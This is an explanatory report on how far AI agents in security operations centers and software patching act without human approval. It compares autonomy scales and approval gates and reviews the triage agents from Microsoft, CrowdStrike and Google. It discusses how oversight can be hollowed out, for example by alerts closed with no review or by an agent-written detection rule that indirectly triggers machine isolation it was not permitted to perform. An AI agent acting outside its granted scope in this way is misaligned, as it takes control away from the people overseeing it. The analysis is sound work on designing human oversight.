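# What AI security systems may do without human approval: agentic SOC products, AI vulnerability hunters and automated patching, 2024–2026

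## Security work as a chain of actions, and where approval can be required

Organizations defend their computers through two kinds of work. A security operations center (SOC), the team that receives and responds to an organization's security alerts, looks for attacks in progress. Software developers and security researchers, often at other organizations, look for flaws in programs and repair them before an attacker can use them. Software has long done much of the collecting and sorting, while people made most of the judgments. AI agents, which are language models that choose their own next steps and act through software tools, now do parts of both kinds of work. An agent with enough access can close an alert, cut a laptop off the network or change a line of code before a person has reviewed the decision.

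Security work is a chain of separate actions, and whether an AI system should wait for human approval depends on which action it is about to take. Approval may matter a great deal at one step and be pointless at the next.

### From alert to recovery

Much of what a SOC sees comes through two kinds of software. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual laptops and servers, records activity, flags abnormal behaviour and can carry out commands there, such as disconnecting the machine from the network. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency that advises on cyber security, describes security information and event management (SIEM) software as collecting logs from across a network into one place and applying rules that raise an alert when activity looks unusual.

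An alert means only that some activity matched a rule. An administrator who runs a remote-control tool during planned maintenance may set off the same rule as an intruder. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls such an alert a benign trigger, meaning that the rule worked but the activity was legitimate. Only a check of the local context can distinguish it from an attack.

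Triage is a first pass in which the analyst or agent either closes the alert or escalates it for investigation. In an investigation, the analyst or agent gathers evidence from other machines and other times, such as what else the computer did that morning, whether the same account signed in elsewhere, and which other machines contacted the same address. The investigation ends in a verdict that the alert is benign, suspicious or malicious.

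A malicious verdict usually leads to containment, which limits an attack in progress. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives quarantining malware and moving a compromised machine to an isolated network as examples. Responders then remove whatever the attacker left behind. In recovery, staff restore files from clean backups, change passwords and confirm that systems work normally.

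Real incidents do not strictly follow that order. A responder may isolate a machine on suspicion and investigate afterwards. A team may also delay containment to watch the intruder and collect evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access or reach other systems.

### Playbooks and agents

SOCs automated some of these steps before language models arrived. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs playbooks, which are instructions that people write in advance for a particular kind of event. A playbook for a suspicious sign-in might look up the network address on a list of known attackers, end the user's session if the address is on the list, and open a ticket for an analyst if it isn't. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations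 Centers* that such rigid rules often fail to adapt to new patterns of attack.

An agent can start from the same alert without the script, choosing each query based on what it has found so far. It might pull the user's earlier sign-ins, find one from the same country last spring, search the mail log for a travel booking, find none, and then check whether the account has any new mail-forwarding rules. Tsegai and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that earlier automation could weigh a good deal of context but followed a fixed procedure and could not fetch more when the evidence was insufficient.

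When a playbook disconnects a machine with nobody watching, somebody has already approved that action in general terms by writing or switching on the rule, and they could read every branch beforehand. People can approve an agent's tools and limit their use, but they can't approve its sequence of actions in advance, because the agent hasn't chosen it yet. ASD warns that badly configured SOAR software may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolate systems that people need, but when a playbook causes that mistake, an engineer can trace it to a rule and fix the rule.

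### From flaw to deployed fix

In software repair, the chain begins when a researcher or an agent finds an apparent flaw in code. For example, a program might read a length from an incoming file and copy that many bytes into a space that holds only 256. The flaw may be harmless in practice, so the next step is to produce a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that shows the flaw is real by making the program fail. Here it would be a file with a stated length of 10,000 and enough data to match.

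The finder then reports the flaw to the maintainer, the person or group responsible for the software. Under coordinated disclosure, the report is private, which gives the maintainer time to fix the flaw before it is published. Someone writes a patch and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the main code that waits for review. Merging accepts the change, and deployment installs the new version on running systems, which remain exposed until then.

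These steps often cross from one organization to another, while a SOC's steps mostly do not. A finder at one company normally can't merge code into another's project, and the maintainer of a free software library can't install the new version on a hospital's servers. So the agent's operator can't remove some of the checkpoints on this chain.

The two chains also connect. Nelson and colleagues treat fixing the exploited vulnerabilities as part of removing an attacker, and installing patches as part of recovery. An incident in one organization's SOC can therefore end with the organization deploying a patch that someone outside it wrote.

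### Where a gate can stand

An approval gate is a point in a workflow where the system stops until a person consents. A gate puts a human *in the loop*: the action does not happen without them. A human is *on the loop* when the action happens by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. Gates could stand at any of these points:

| Step | What an agent might do | What a person would decide at a gate |
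|---|---|---|
| Triage | Close the alert or escalate it | Is it safe to stop looking? |
| Investigation | Search logs, open files, message an employee | May the agent see this data or contact this person? |
| Verdict | Label the activity | Does the evidence support the label? |
| Containment | Isolate a machine, disable an account | Is the disruption worth it? |
| Recovery | Restore files, reconnect the machine | Has the attacker really gone? |
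| Finding a flaw | Read and run the code | May the agent test this software? |
| Proving it | Build an input that breaks the program | Where may that input run? |
| Reporting it | Write to the maintainer | Is the report accurate and worth the maintainer's time? |
| Writing a patch | Open a pull request | Is the change fit to propose? |
| Merging | Accept the change into the main code | Does it fix the flaw without breaking anything else? |
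| Deploying | Install the new version | Is now a good time, and is there a way back? |

Requiring approval at every step would make the agent much less useful, and it would probably make the organization less safe. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that constant approval requests can produce habituation, fatigue and superficial consent. Unnecessary requests during investigation therefore weaken the approval check at containment, because the same tired analyst handles both. The paper recommends focusing human attention on consequential changes that are hard to reverse, situations where uncertainty is high, and actions that affect people other than the one who set the agent to work.

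When an approval gate is removed, people still have to set the agent's scope beforehand and check and repair its work afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes a related point about the phrase "human in the loop", which can describe a person who approves a plan, one who monitors a stream of actions or one who inspects the finished work. On this view, an approval button is little evidence of effective oversight until somebody has measured whether the person using it catches errors.

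Approval can also be required in certain circumstances instead of at certain steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in its companion report on agents, cites a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. Under rules like these, an agent might disable an intern's account immediately but need approval to disable the finance director's.

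### Capability, permission and practice

Suppose an agent can use the EDR command that isolates a machine, and in a test it does so correctly without approval. The vendor ships the product with a setting that makes isolation wait for an analyst. One customer keeps that setting, while another removes the wait for laptops but keeps it for servers. People who disagree about whether the product isolates machines without approval may be describing the test, the default setting or a particular customer's configuration.

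Capability is what a system can do without restrictions, as shown in tests and competitions. Permission is what the vendor allows or sets as the default, as documented in manuals and configuration pages. Practice is what customers switch on, and evidence of it comes only from surveys, usage records or the customers themselves. Neither a strong test result nor a cautious default is evidence of the settings customers use.

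*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype triage agent that decides whether to escalate or close each alert. A separate layer of software logs its decisions and restricts it to read-only actions, so it cannot change a system based on what it decides.

Definitions of agentic AI also differ in whether they describe what the technology can do or what buyers should let it do. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes agents that can reason, plan and act "without requiring human intervention". *What Is an Agentic SOC?*, an explainer from the security vendor Rapid7, defines an agentic SOC, where agents do part of the triage, investigation and response, as working under human-defined constraints, and lists human approval for high-impact decisions among its features. The two definitions are compatible because only Rapid7's is about what a buyer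 should allow.

Responsibility is divided in a similar way. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers build the mechanisms that make an agent pause, and deployers, the organizations that use the agent, choose which kinds of oversight apply in their setting. Advice to deployers tends to be cautious. ASD (2026) recommends granting minimum permissions, requiring human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and starting with lower-risk uses. Requiring approval still achieves very little if an analyst approves every request without reading it.

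### Four properties that decide whether an action needs a gate

Vendors and researchers assign autonomy levels to whole systems, but the case for requiring human approval depends on the individual action, and mainly on four of its properties.

Reversibility is the degree to which an action's effects can be undone. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) contrast irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, with reversible ones, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, and argue for stricter controls on the irreversible ones. Even when an action can be undone, someone has to notice the mistake while undoing it still helps.

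Blast radius is how much a wrong action would affect. Isolating one laptop stops one person from working, but isolating the sign-in server may stop everybody. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) grades the tasks that people bring to AI assistants, and it scores irreversibility separately from external visibility and impact. Visibility and impact together are close to what security staff mean by blast radius.

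Harm can build up while an action waits for approval. This is a reason not to require approval, and it is a stronger reason in security than in most office work because an attacker is using the time. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a delegated task, from complexity to subjectivity, but they don't include the harm caused by delay. Leaving it out is reasonable for a task like booking travel, but it is a serious omission when the task is stopping an intruder.

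Ease of checking is how little effort it takes to establish that an action was right. Tomašev and colleagues, who call this verifiability, put mathematical proofs at the easy end and open-ended research at the hard end. Easy checking can count for or against an approval gate, because a person's approval adds less if software can do the checking but takes almost no effort if a person can check in a minute.

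According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the official guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high", with system resets and the deletion of critical records among its examples. That criterion covers reversibility and blast radius, but it leaves open what to do when waiting is also harmful, as it usually is in containment.

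When an employee forwards an email that looks like an attempt to steal a password, an agent may examine the sender and the link, find nothing wrong and close the phishing report as benign. Closing the report changes nothing on any machine, and an analyst can reopen it with one click. But the analyst needs a reason to look, and Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may receive no further review. If the agent was wrong and the reassured employee types in the password, reopening the report won't undo the theft. The blast radius starts at one mailbox and grows if the same message reached the whole company and the agent misjudged every report of it.

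A real phishing email needs fast escalation, but delaying the closure of a report mainly makes the reporter wait and lengthens an analyst's queue. The harder problem is verifying that an email is harmless. A fake sign-in page proves that an email is malicious, but no equally clear evidence proves that one is safe, and a search that returns no records may have missed something. Requiring approval for every closure still seems excessive. A reasonable compromise would let the agent close a report when it has positive evidence that the email is harmless, such as a match with a notice the payroll department really sent. An analyst would handle the rest and review a sample of the reports the agent closed.

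The patch for the 256-byte flaw is a one-line bounds check that rejects any file with a stated length over 256 bytes. Developers keep a history of every change, so a maintainer can undo the merge in minutes. But in a public project, the new line will already have shown attackers where the flaw was, and the flaw remains in every copy that nobody has updated. The blast radius depends on what happens after the merge. Where merged code ships automatically, merging is in effect deploying, and a faulty check could break the program for all its users. Delay does little harm while the flaw is private and a great deal once attackers are exploiting it.

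Checking is far easier than in the phishing case. The maintainer reruns the proof of vulnerability, sees that the program no longer fails, runs the project's existing tests and reads the changed line. This would miss some mistakes. The same unsafe copy may occur in another function, or the new check may also reject files of exactly 256 bytes, which are legitimate. A maintainer who knows the code has a fair chance of spotting either one, so requiring approval for a single patch seems well worth the effort. Review becomes less reliable as pull requests multiply, since a maintainer who faces two hundred one-line fixes will not spend a minute on each.

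## How autonomy levels are defined, and why the scales disagree

An autonomy level is a position on a scale of how much a system does before, or without, a person's approval. The best-known scale is J3016, a standard for cars from the engineering body SAE, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). In *The Autonomous SOC Manifesto*, Shuja (2026) attributes the standard's success to clear definitions, which gave regulators, insurers and manufacturers a common vocabulary. Security has several scales modeled on J3016, and they can place the same product at quite different levels.

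### A five-level scale with a formula

Mohsin and colleagues adapted the levels of driving automation into five levels for the SOC. At Level 0, analysts read raw logs and block addresses by hand. At Level 1, software ranks alerts and suggests actions, and analysts decide. At Level 2, software prepares a response and waits for an analyst to approve the critical parts. At Level 3, agents remove phishing emails, block addresses and isolate machines by themselves, while analysts check periodically and intervene when an agent flags something uncertain or new. At Level 4, agents hunt for intruders, contain them, start the recovery and update their own detection models, while analysts audit the results and set policy.

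Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a guide from a security vendor, treats this as the one scale worth adopting, partly because it is peer-reviewed. The guide dates its publication in *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology* to July 30, 2026. The preprint is marked only "Manuscript submitted to ACM", so Vectra is the only source for the journal publication.

Mohsin and colleagues assign people a role at each level, with a human in control at Level 1, on the loop at Levels 2 and 3, and out of the loop at Level 4. The Level 2 role is oddly named, because software at that level stops for approval, which usually means a human is *in* the loop.

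The paper does not give a trust score for each autonomy level. It treats trust as unimportant at Levels 0 and 1, where analysts check everything anyway, and as significant from Level 2 upwards. Instead, it rates trust by task: high for blocking a known malicious address, medium for sorting phishing emails with human review, and low for investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The table's key defines these ratings as the trust required for safe delegation, which makes little sense for the unknown flaw, since a low rating would mean that the investigation needs little trust to delegate. The ratings are surely meant to show how much trust there is, because the surrounding text explains that people keep control of that task when trust is insufficient.

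Their formula for autonomy is:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is trust in the system, each between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂, also between 0 and 1, set how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty. Human involvement is H = 1 − A, where A is autonomy. An A of about 0 means Level 0, 0.2 to 0.4 means Level 1, 0.4 to 0.6 means Level 2, 0.7 to 0.8 means Level 3, and 0.9 to 1.0 means Level 4.

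In an example with illustrative numbers, an agent is about to isolate an employee's laptop. Its explanations are fairly good (0.6), its record is short (0.3) and its certainty is low (0.3). With equal weights, T = (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.4. If complexity is 0.4, risk is 0.6 and both λ weights are 0.5, then A = 1 − (0.2 + 0.3)(0.6) = 0.7. This is the bottom of Level 3, so the agent may isolate the laptop without approval. If the same agent is about to isolate the company's sign-in server, with complexity 0.8 and risk 1.0, then A = 1 − (0.4 + 0.5)(0.6) = 0.46. This is Level 2, so an analyst has to approve.

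That result is sensible, but the formula breaks easily. The definition doesn't require the two weights to add up to 1, and if both are 1, the server scores −0.08, below the bottom of the scale. If trust in the laptop case rises to 0.7, A becomes 0.85, which doesn't belong to any level. Perfect trust cancels the risk term, so a perfectly trusted agent gets full autonomy to wipe a database. The formula, like Tomašev and colleagues' list of task characteristics, also leaves out the harm caused by delay. It is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers autonomy than for calculating a level.

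### What the other scales measure

Shuja is the chief executive of SIRP Labs, which sells a SOC platform, and the manifesto's scale has six levels. The numbers look like those of the academic scale, but from Level 2 upwards they mean different things:

| Level | Academic scale | SIRP scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything | Analysts do everything |
| 1 | Software ranks alerts and recommends actions | Software finds and ranks alerts |
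| 2 | Software prepares responses and waits for approval of critical steps | Software triages alerts and filters out false ones; people investigate and respond |
| 3 | Agents act and call analysts in exceptional cases | Agents investigate and take low-risk actions; people approve high-impact ones |
| 4 | Agents run the SOC; analysts audit and set policy | Agents handle most incidents; people take the exceptions and update policy |
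| 5 | No such level | People only set policy |

SIRP's scale also uses an "autonomous action rate", the share of all incidents that a system takes from detection to documentation without a person approving or changing anything. Shuja proposes 0 to 10% for Level 2, 20 to 50% for Level 3 and 70 to 90% for Level 4, and presents these as starting points from experience, not industry benchmarks. The rate depends heavily on the customer's mix of incidents, so the same product will rate higher at a company that gets mostly crude phishing emails than at one that mostly faces subtle misuse of administrator accounts.

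The manifesto includes Level 5 for completeness but argues against trying to reach it, because responding to an attack involves judgments about proportion, privacy, damage to the business and acceptable collateral harm, and Shuja wants people to keep making them. Its stated goal is Level 4, and as of April 2026 no system had been independently verified as operating at that level in production. SIRP is itself building toward Level 4, though the argument doesn't depend on that. At the top of the academic scale, analysts audit and set policy without intervening in routine work. The scale treats this as the natural end of the progression, but it falls somewhere between SIRP's Levels 4 and 5, close to what the manifesto warns against.

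According to Vectra AI, an October 2025 report by the analyst firm Gartner separates AI SOC Agents, which act autonomously, from Cybersecurity AI Assistants, which only support a person. The split helps counter "agent washing", where a vendor sells a chatbot as an agent, but it is less useful for deciding on approval gates. Vectra matches assistants to Level 1 of the academic scale and agents to Levels 2 through 4, so the agent category includes both tools that ask before every critical step and tools that run the whole SOC.

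Microsoft's *The Agentic SOC*, a 2026 white paper, describes three stages. In SOC I an organization unifies its security data, in SOC II it adds generative AI to help analysts, and in SOC III it deploys agents that carry out tasks such as isolating compromised devices. Microsoft advises against perfecting one stage before starting the next. The stages describe what an organization has installed, and a SOC III team could still require approval for every action its agents take. *Crawl, Walk, Run*, a 2026 post by kfriedemann on Microsoft's security blog, offers another three-step model of the order in which to adopt AI.

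### One product on several rungs

Dropzone AI sells an agent that investigates alerts. Shuja places it at Level 2, where a person must approve anything the software recommends. Dropzone AI's own spectrum has five steps: manual triage, playbooks, AI-assisted investigation, agents with human oversight, and full autonomy. Its product fits the fourth step. Customers start by approving each closure and response, and can later let the agent close benign investigations and begin routine responses while analysts supervise. On the academic scale, that change moves the product from Level 2 to Level 3. On Gartner's split, it would presumably be an AI SOC Agent both before and after the change.

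The manifesto's placements rely on public descriptions, and Shuja says nobody has validated them independently. Still, the behaviour Dropzone advertises goes beyond the manifesto's Level 2. Both the scales and customers' settings contribute to the disagreement.

Autonomy ratings also depend on what counts as one product. Shuja puts Microsoft Copilot for Security at Level 1, where people make every investigation and response decision, but Microsoft also offers a Phishing Triage Agent that dismisses benign messages by itself. The Level 1 rating is right only if the agent is a separate product from the assistant, a distinction that may not matter to a buyer who gets both from Microsoft.

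The names of the levels also cause confusion. Mohsin and colleagues title their Level 3 "Conditionally Autonomous Operations (Human-in-the-Loop)", but two sentences later they describe its analysts as on the loop. "On the loop" is accurate, because the agents act first and involve people only in exceptional cases.

Vectra AI reproduces the Level 3 title word for word, and its comparison of scales places "human in the loop" at Levels 2 to 3 and "on the loop" near Level 4. A contract that requires a human in the loop could therefore appear to permit an agent that isolates machines without asking anyone. Such a contract should state that the agent must wait for approval before acting.

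### Four cases that strain the definitions

An agent that announces it will disable an account in 15 minutes unless an analyst objects fits neither Level 2 nor a typical Level 3 on the academic scale. Level 2 requires explicit approval, while at a typical Level 3 the analyst can only reverse the action, not prevent it. The effective level depends on staffing, because the arrangement works almost like an approval gate when an attentive analyst is on shift, but when nobody is there, the agent acts alone after a 15-minute delay.

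Shuja's action rate would even rise with inattention, because each unread announcement could help an incident count as resolved without human approval. The human here is on the loop, and it is useful to ask how often anyone has used the veto. If the action instead lapses after 15 minutes of silence, the timer becomes an ordinary approval gate.

A manager might also approve a whole class of actions in advance, such as isolating any employee laptop with confirmed ransomware. As with a playbook, every isolation then has a human decision behind it, though that decision may have been made long before. On the academic scale, an agent with such a rule is at Level 3, the same as an agent without one.

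SACR's *AI SOC Technoscope Series*, a 2026 report from an analyst firm, describes four stages of authority. Under advisory authority, the software only recommends actions. Under approval-bounded authority, it prepares an action for a person to approve. Under policy-bounded authority, it can act without case-by-case approval on approved kinds of action, assets and accounts. Proven authority gives it the same freedom for as long as the record on that action stays within accepted limits.

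Even policy-bounded authority leaves open who decides whether a case belongs to the approved class. If "confirmed ransomware" means that a file matches a published list, ordinary software can check the match, and the manager knew what the approval covered. If it means that the agent has concluded the file is ransomware, the agent's own verdict authorizes it to act, and the manager has approved much more, probably without noticing.

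An agent that writes detection rules is harder to place on an autonomy scale. Suppose the SOC already isolates any machine that triggers a high-severity rule. The agent has no permission to isolate machines itself, but if it writes a high-severity rule that matches the company's backup program, the existing automation could take every server offline.

Vectra AI describes an access-control flaw, CVE-2026-72665, published in August 2026, that could let people who write and test detection rules trigger response actions without the privileges those actions normally need. The vendor patched it, and there is no documented exploitation. A SOC that connects an agent's rules to automatic containment deliberately creates the same path from writing a rule to triggering a response.

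Rating each action separately does not by itself stop an agent from writing a detection rule that triggers isolation without approval. Dropzone AI's table sets oversight by function, with separate rows for detection engineering and automated remediation. A person leads rule writing in that table, which would catch the problem, but only while that row stays unchanged. A safer principle is to rate each action at the level of the most serious action it can trigger before another check. A person would then approve the agent's rule before it could trigger isolation, or the rule would only raise alerts for its first weeks.

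The remaining case is an agent closing an alert that nobody will reopen, which matters because the alert could be a real intrusion. In Dropzone's mature setup for triage, the agent closes benign alerts and analysts review the escalations. The analysts are therefore on the loop only for escalated alerts, and nobody has to look at the closed ones. Mohsin and colleagues let software dismiss false positives at Levels 2 and 3 but keep analysts involved in the dismissals, so those levels assume a review that a busy SOC may never do.

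SIRP's scale has trouble here too, because it apparently doesn't count discarding a false alert as an action. Its Level 2 systems filter out 50 to 80% of the noise but have an action rate of at most 10%. If no human reviews a sample of the closed alerts, the system is at Level 4 for that action, regardless of its configured level.

### One level for a product, or one for each kind of action

These cases favour rating individual actions. SACR argues for this most fully, describing autonomy as "A portfolio, not a level." On the same day, one platform might have proven authority to quarantine confirmed malicious email, policy-bounded authority to block a known bad address, approval-bounded authority to isolate a laptop, and only advisory authority over administrator accounts. SACR calls a platform-wide autonomy percentage "particularly weak" evidence, and the objection applies to SIRP's action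 rate, which counts quarantining an email and disabling an administrator account equally.

A ladder of autonomy levels also implies that a product should aim for the next level. SACR expects some high-impact actions to always need approval, however well the software performs. A per-action rating can record that as a settled decision, while a ladder makes the product look stalled.

People who publish product-wide scales tend to rate individual actions instead when they give practical advice. The academic formula gave the same agent Level 3 for a laptop and Level 2 for a server, because complexity and risk depend on the task. Mohsin and colleagues found much the same with CyberAlly, the assistant they tested in simulated attacks on a port. It worked at Level 1 when analysts verified each alert it flagged, at Level 2 during investigations, and at Level 3 for low-risk tasks once it had earned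 some trust.

In addition to its three stages, Microsoft sets a rule for individual actions. Agents may add context to alerts on their own but need approval to isolate an account, and only people may declare a breach. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, 2025) defines four agent roles (Assistant, Auto-Pilot, Companion and Operator) so that a SOC can delegate differently by function. Vectra, which uses the academic ladder, describes current practice as Levels 1 to 2, with Level 3 emerging for narrow classes of action.

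There is still a good case for a single number. SACR counts more than 60 vendors whose main business is AI for the SOC, and no purchasing team will compare 60 grids of ten actions each. A single number lets the team rule out most vendors quickly. A contract can cap it, a regulator can use it as a threshold for audits, and an insurer can put it on a form. With a grid, each vendor could also dispute ten ratings instead of one. Shuja makes a fair point about cars, that a crude scale everyone shares can do more good than several refined ones that only their creators use.

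Shuja rates a system by its weakest dimension, arguing that governance limits what the system can safely do. A product with Level 3 decision-making and Level 1 governance is therefore rated Level 1. This is reasonable advice for vendors, but a buyer who reads "Level 1" will picture an assistant that ranks alerts, when the product can act on its own and has hardly any controls. For purchasing and regulation, the reported level should instead be the highest at which the product, as configured, can complete any action, including closures and actions its rules trigger.

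A maximum is crude too, because it gives the same score to a product that quarantines email by itself and one that isolates servers by itself. That is tolerable if the score is used only to choose which products to examine more closely. That examination has to assess each action separately, and SACR's list of what to record for each one is a good template: which incidents qualify, what evidence the system needs and how strong it must be, how far the action may reach, who is accountable for it, how much a mistake would affect, how to undo it, and how the system has performed on similar actions so far.

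## Closing alerts without an analyst

Microsoft's triage agent closes an alert without an analyst's approval if it judges the alert to be a false alarm. The equivalent agents from CrowdStrike and Google only give a verdict, but customers can set up an automatic step that closes the alert based on that verdict. All three products reached customers in 2025 or later.

### From alert to verdict

Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how Google's Triage and Investigation Agent reaches a verdict. Suppose an alert reports that an accountant's laptop has run a long, scrambled command in PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows. By default, the agent waits five minutes before it starts, because related log entries may still be arriving. It then makes a first assessment from the alert's own details and ends the investigation if it classifies the alert as low risk.

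Otherwise the agent runs several checks in parallel. It looks up files and network addresses in Google's threat intelligence and finds when they first and last appeared in the organization's logs. It searches for related network traffic, reads the rest of the case, and rebuilds the process tree, which records which program started which. On the accountant's laptop, the process tree might be almost enough to judge the alert. The command is probably routine if the company's software-update tool started it, but probably not if an email attachment did.

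The agent then looks for gaps in what it has found and plans further searches. It might decode the command, find a web address inside it and check whether other machines have contacted that address. It finishes with a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level and a written explanation. Google says an investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most.

The verdict has no middle value for "suspicious", so only the confidence level can show doubt. Alerts that exit at the first assessment get the least investigation, and they are probably the ones the agent most confidently labels benign. A customer who lets software close every high-confidence false positive may therefore be closing some alerts without any search of the logs.

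### Who closes the alert

Microsoft introduced its Phishing Triage Agent in March 2025 to handle emails that employees report as suspicious, and made it generally available at its Ignite conference in November. From the beginning, according to Microsoft's launch post, the agent could close false positives without an analyst. Microsoft now calls it the Security Alert Triage Agent. As of May 2026 it also handled some cloud and identity alerts in preview, including password sprays, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many accounts.

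According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent assigns each alert to itself and tags the incident so that analysts can filter for its work. It resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it classifies an alert as a true positive. In both cases it records its reasoning in the incident.

Customers choose which types of alert the agent handles, but they can't set a confidence threshold to make it close only the clearest cases. Its settings cover identity and role, feedback, and supported alerts. Confidence may still affect its decisions, since a September 2025 post on Microsoft's community blog describes the agent as escalating or resolving alerts "based on severity and confidence".

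To reverse a verdict on one alert, an analyst opens the incident, selects "Change classification" and gives a reason. For email alerts, the analyst can also have the agent turn that reason into a stored lesson and apply it to similar emails. Teaching the agent that a certain sender is legitimate is close to approving a whole class of closures in advance. An analyst needs only the same permissions as the agent to submit a lesson, but rejecting one later requires a Security Administrator. Microsoft checks new lessons for conflicts with old ones, but a mistaken lesson that conflicts with none of them could stay in use for a long time.

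Microsoft was closing alerts automatically before it introduced the agent. Its security suite, Microsoft Defender, has built-in tuning rules that suppress common benign alerts, and it brings an alert back if an automated investigation finds something malicious. One of these rules resolves alerts about reported emails. Customers have to turn off that rule before the agent can work, because the agent ignores alerts that are already resolved. A customer who had relied on the rule would still have alerts closed automatically, but the agent would explain its decisions.

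CrowdStrike, which sells EDR software, launched Charlotte AI Detection Triage in early 2025. CrowdStrike says the agent gives each new detection on a laptop or server a priority, a classification as true or false positive, a recommended course of action, a confidence score and an explanation. According to the company, security teams then use their own criteria and playbooks to decide whether to escalate, close or route the detection. Customers therefore set any confidence threshold for closing, and how a closed detection is reopened presumably depends on their workflow too.

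Second-hand accounts differ on how independently CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI closes alerts. Kowatek's *CrowdStrike's AI slashes manual triage by over 40 hours a week*, a third-party blog post, lists closing low-risk alerts among the product's features, as if the agent did it unaided. LineaEDP's *Charlotte AI Detection Triage*, an Italian version of the launch announcement, describes a model of controlled autonomy in which security teams keep full control of AI-driven decisions. The two accounts are consistent if the alerts are closed by a playbook that the customer has switched on.

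Google Cloud's documentation page *Agentic Automation* explains how a customer can make the triage agent a step in a playbook and branch on its verdict. In the example, the playbook closes the alert if the agent judges it a false positive with high confidence, and sends it to an analyst if the agent judges it a false positive with low or medium confidence. *Google SecOps Q1 2026 Feature Roundup*, a post by a Google employee (lkirkman, 2026), dates the feature's public preview to the first quarter of 2026.

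The customer also decides whether the playbook stops or skips to the next step if the agent's step fails, for example because the agent can't process that type of alert. A customer who chooses to skip needs to make sure that an alert without a verdict can't reach the closing branch.

| Product | May the agent close an alert alone? | Confidence setting | How a person reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
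| Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent | Yes, as announced in March 2025 and still documented in May 2026 | None for the customer to set | Change the classification; for email, optionally teach the agent |
| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage | Only through the customer's criteria and playbooks, since early 2025 | The agent gives a score; the customer decides how to use it | Depends on the customer's workflow |
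| Google Triage and Investigation Agent | Only through a playbook, in preview since early 2026 | The customer's choice; Google's example requires high confidence | Re-run the investigation; reopening depends on the customer's workflow |

Google's wider marketing is harder to reconcile with this. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* describes an autonomous SOC that completes whole workflows while "keeping the human in the loop for final decision-making and oversight". If a playbook automatically closes high-confidence false positives, no human is in the loop for those alerts. Somebody approved that branch when they built it, but afterwards people can at most be on the loop, and only if they review the alerts it closes.

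### What Google announced and what it shipped

In April 2025, *The dawn of agentic AI in security operations* (Chakravarty and Ganti, 2025) listed nine SOC functions that Google believed software could automate, from data management and alert triage to response, threat hunting and writing detection rules. The post presented this list as a vision and introduced only two agents, one for triaging alerts and one for analyzing malware. Google expected both to reach selected customers in preview by the middle of 2025.

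Months after the April announcement, Computer Weekly reported that the alert investigation agent was entering preview. Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead* announced a wider public preview in November 2025, and the agent was generally available by June 2026. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* repeats Google's figure of more than 5 million alerts investigated by then. That figure shows heavy use but doesn't measure how many verdicts were right.

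The free trial was much more limited. When it began in April 2026, Google Cloud's *Google Agentic SOC trial details* listed a limit of 10 investigations an hour for customers on the basic eligible package and 20 for those on the higher packages, half of them automatic. By August, Google Cloud had extended the trial by two months and cut the limit for the higher packages to 10, according to its *Participate in the Agentic SOC trial*. Five automatic investigations an hour is at most 120 a day, enough for about one in eight alerts at a SOC that receives 1,000 a day. The agent has no queue, so it doesn't automatically return to alerts it missed.

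Since the trial began, Google has put two more agents into public preview, one that hunts for threats (August 3) and one that drafts detection rules (August 18), according to its release notes (Google Cloud, *Google SecOps*, 2026). Press reports in April differed on the status of both. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps*, wrote that Google had released them along with a third agent that gathers context from other companies' products, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they were only entering preview.

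Google's billing is a better guide to what it considers finished. Since July 2026 it has charged for agents in Security Tokens, which only generally available agents use. In late August, Google Cloud's *Google SecOps Agentic SOC Security Tokens pricing and billing* listed one agent, for triage and investigation. Sixteen months after presenting its vision of nine functions, Google was charging for one agent that covered two of them. At least two more agents were in public preview.

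The billing model also affects coverage. Customers on the higher packages get a daily token allowance, and once it runs out, no new investigation can start unless they have bought more. On a busy day, alerts that arrive late in the day may get no verdict. They would stay open unless the customer's playbook does something else with them.

### What the benchmarks measure

CrowdStrike says that its agent has scored over 98% accuracy against the decisions of the company's own managed-response team. This measures agreement with CrowdStrike's analysts, so the agent is marked correct when it repeats their mistakes. The figure also combines two very different errors, closing a real attack and escalating a harmless alert. If 10 of 1,000 detections were real attacks, an agent with 98% accuracy would make 20 errors and could miss all 10 attacks. An agent that called every detection benign would score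 99%. The share of real attacks among CrowdStrike's detections may be much higher, but without that share and a breakdown of the errors, nobody can work out how many attacks its agent would close.

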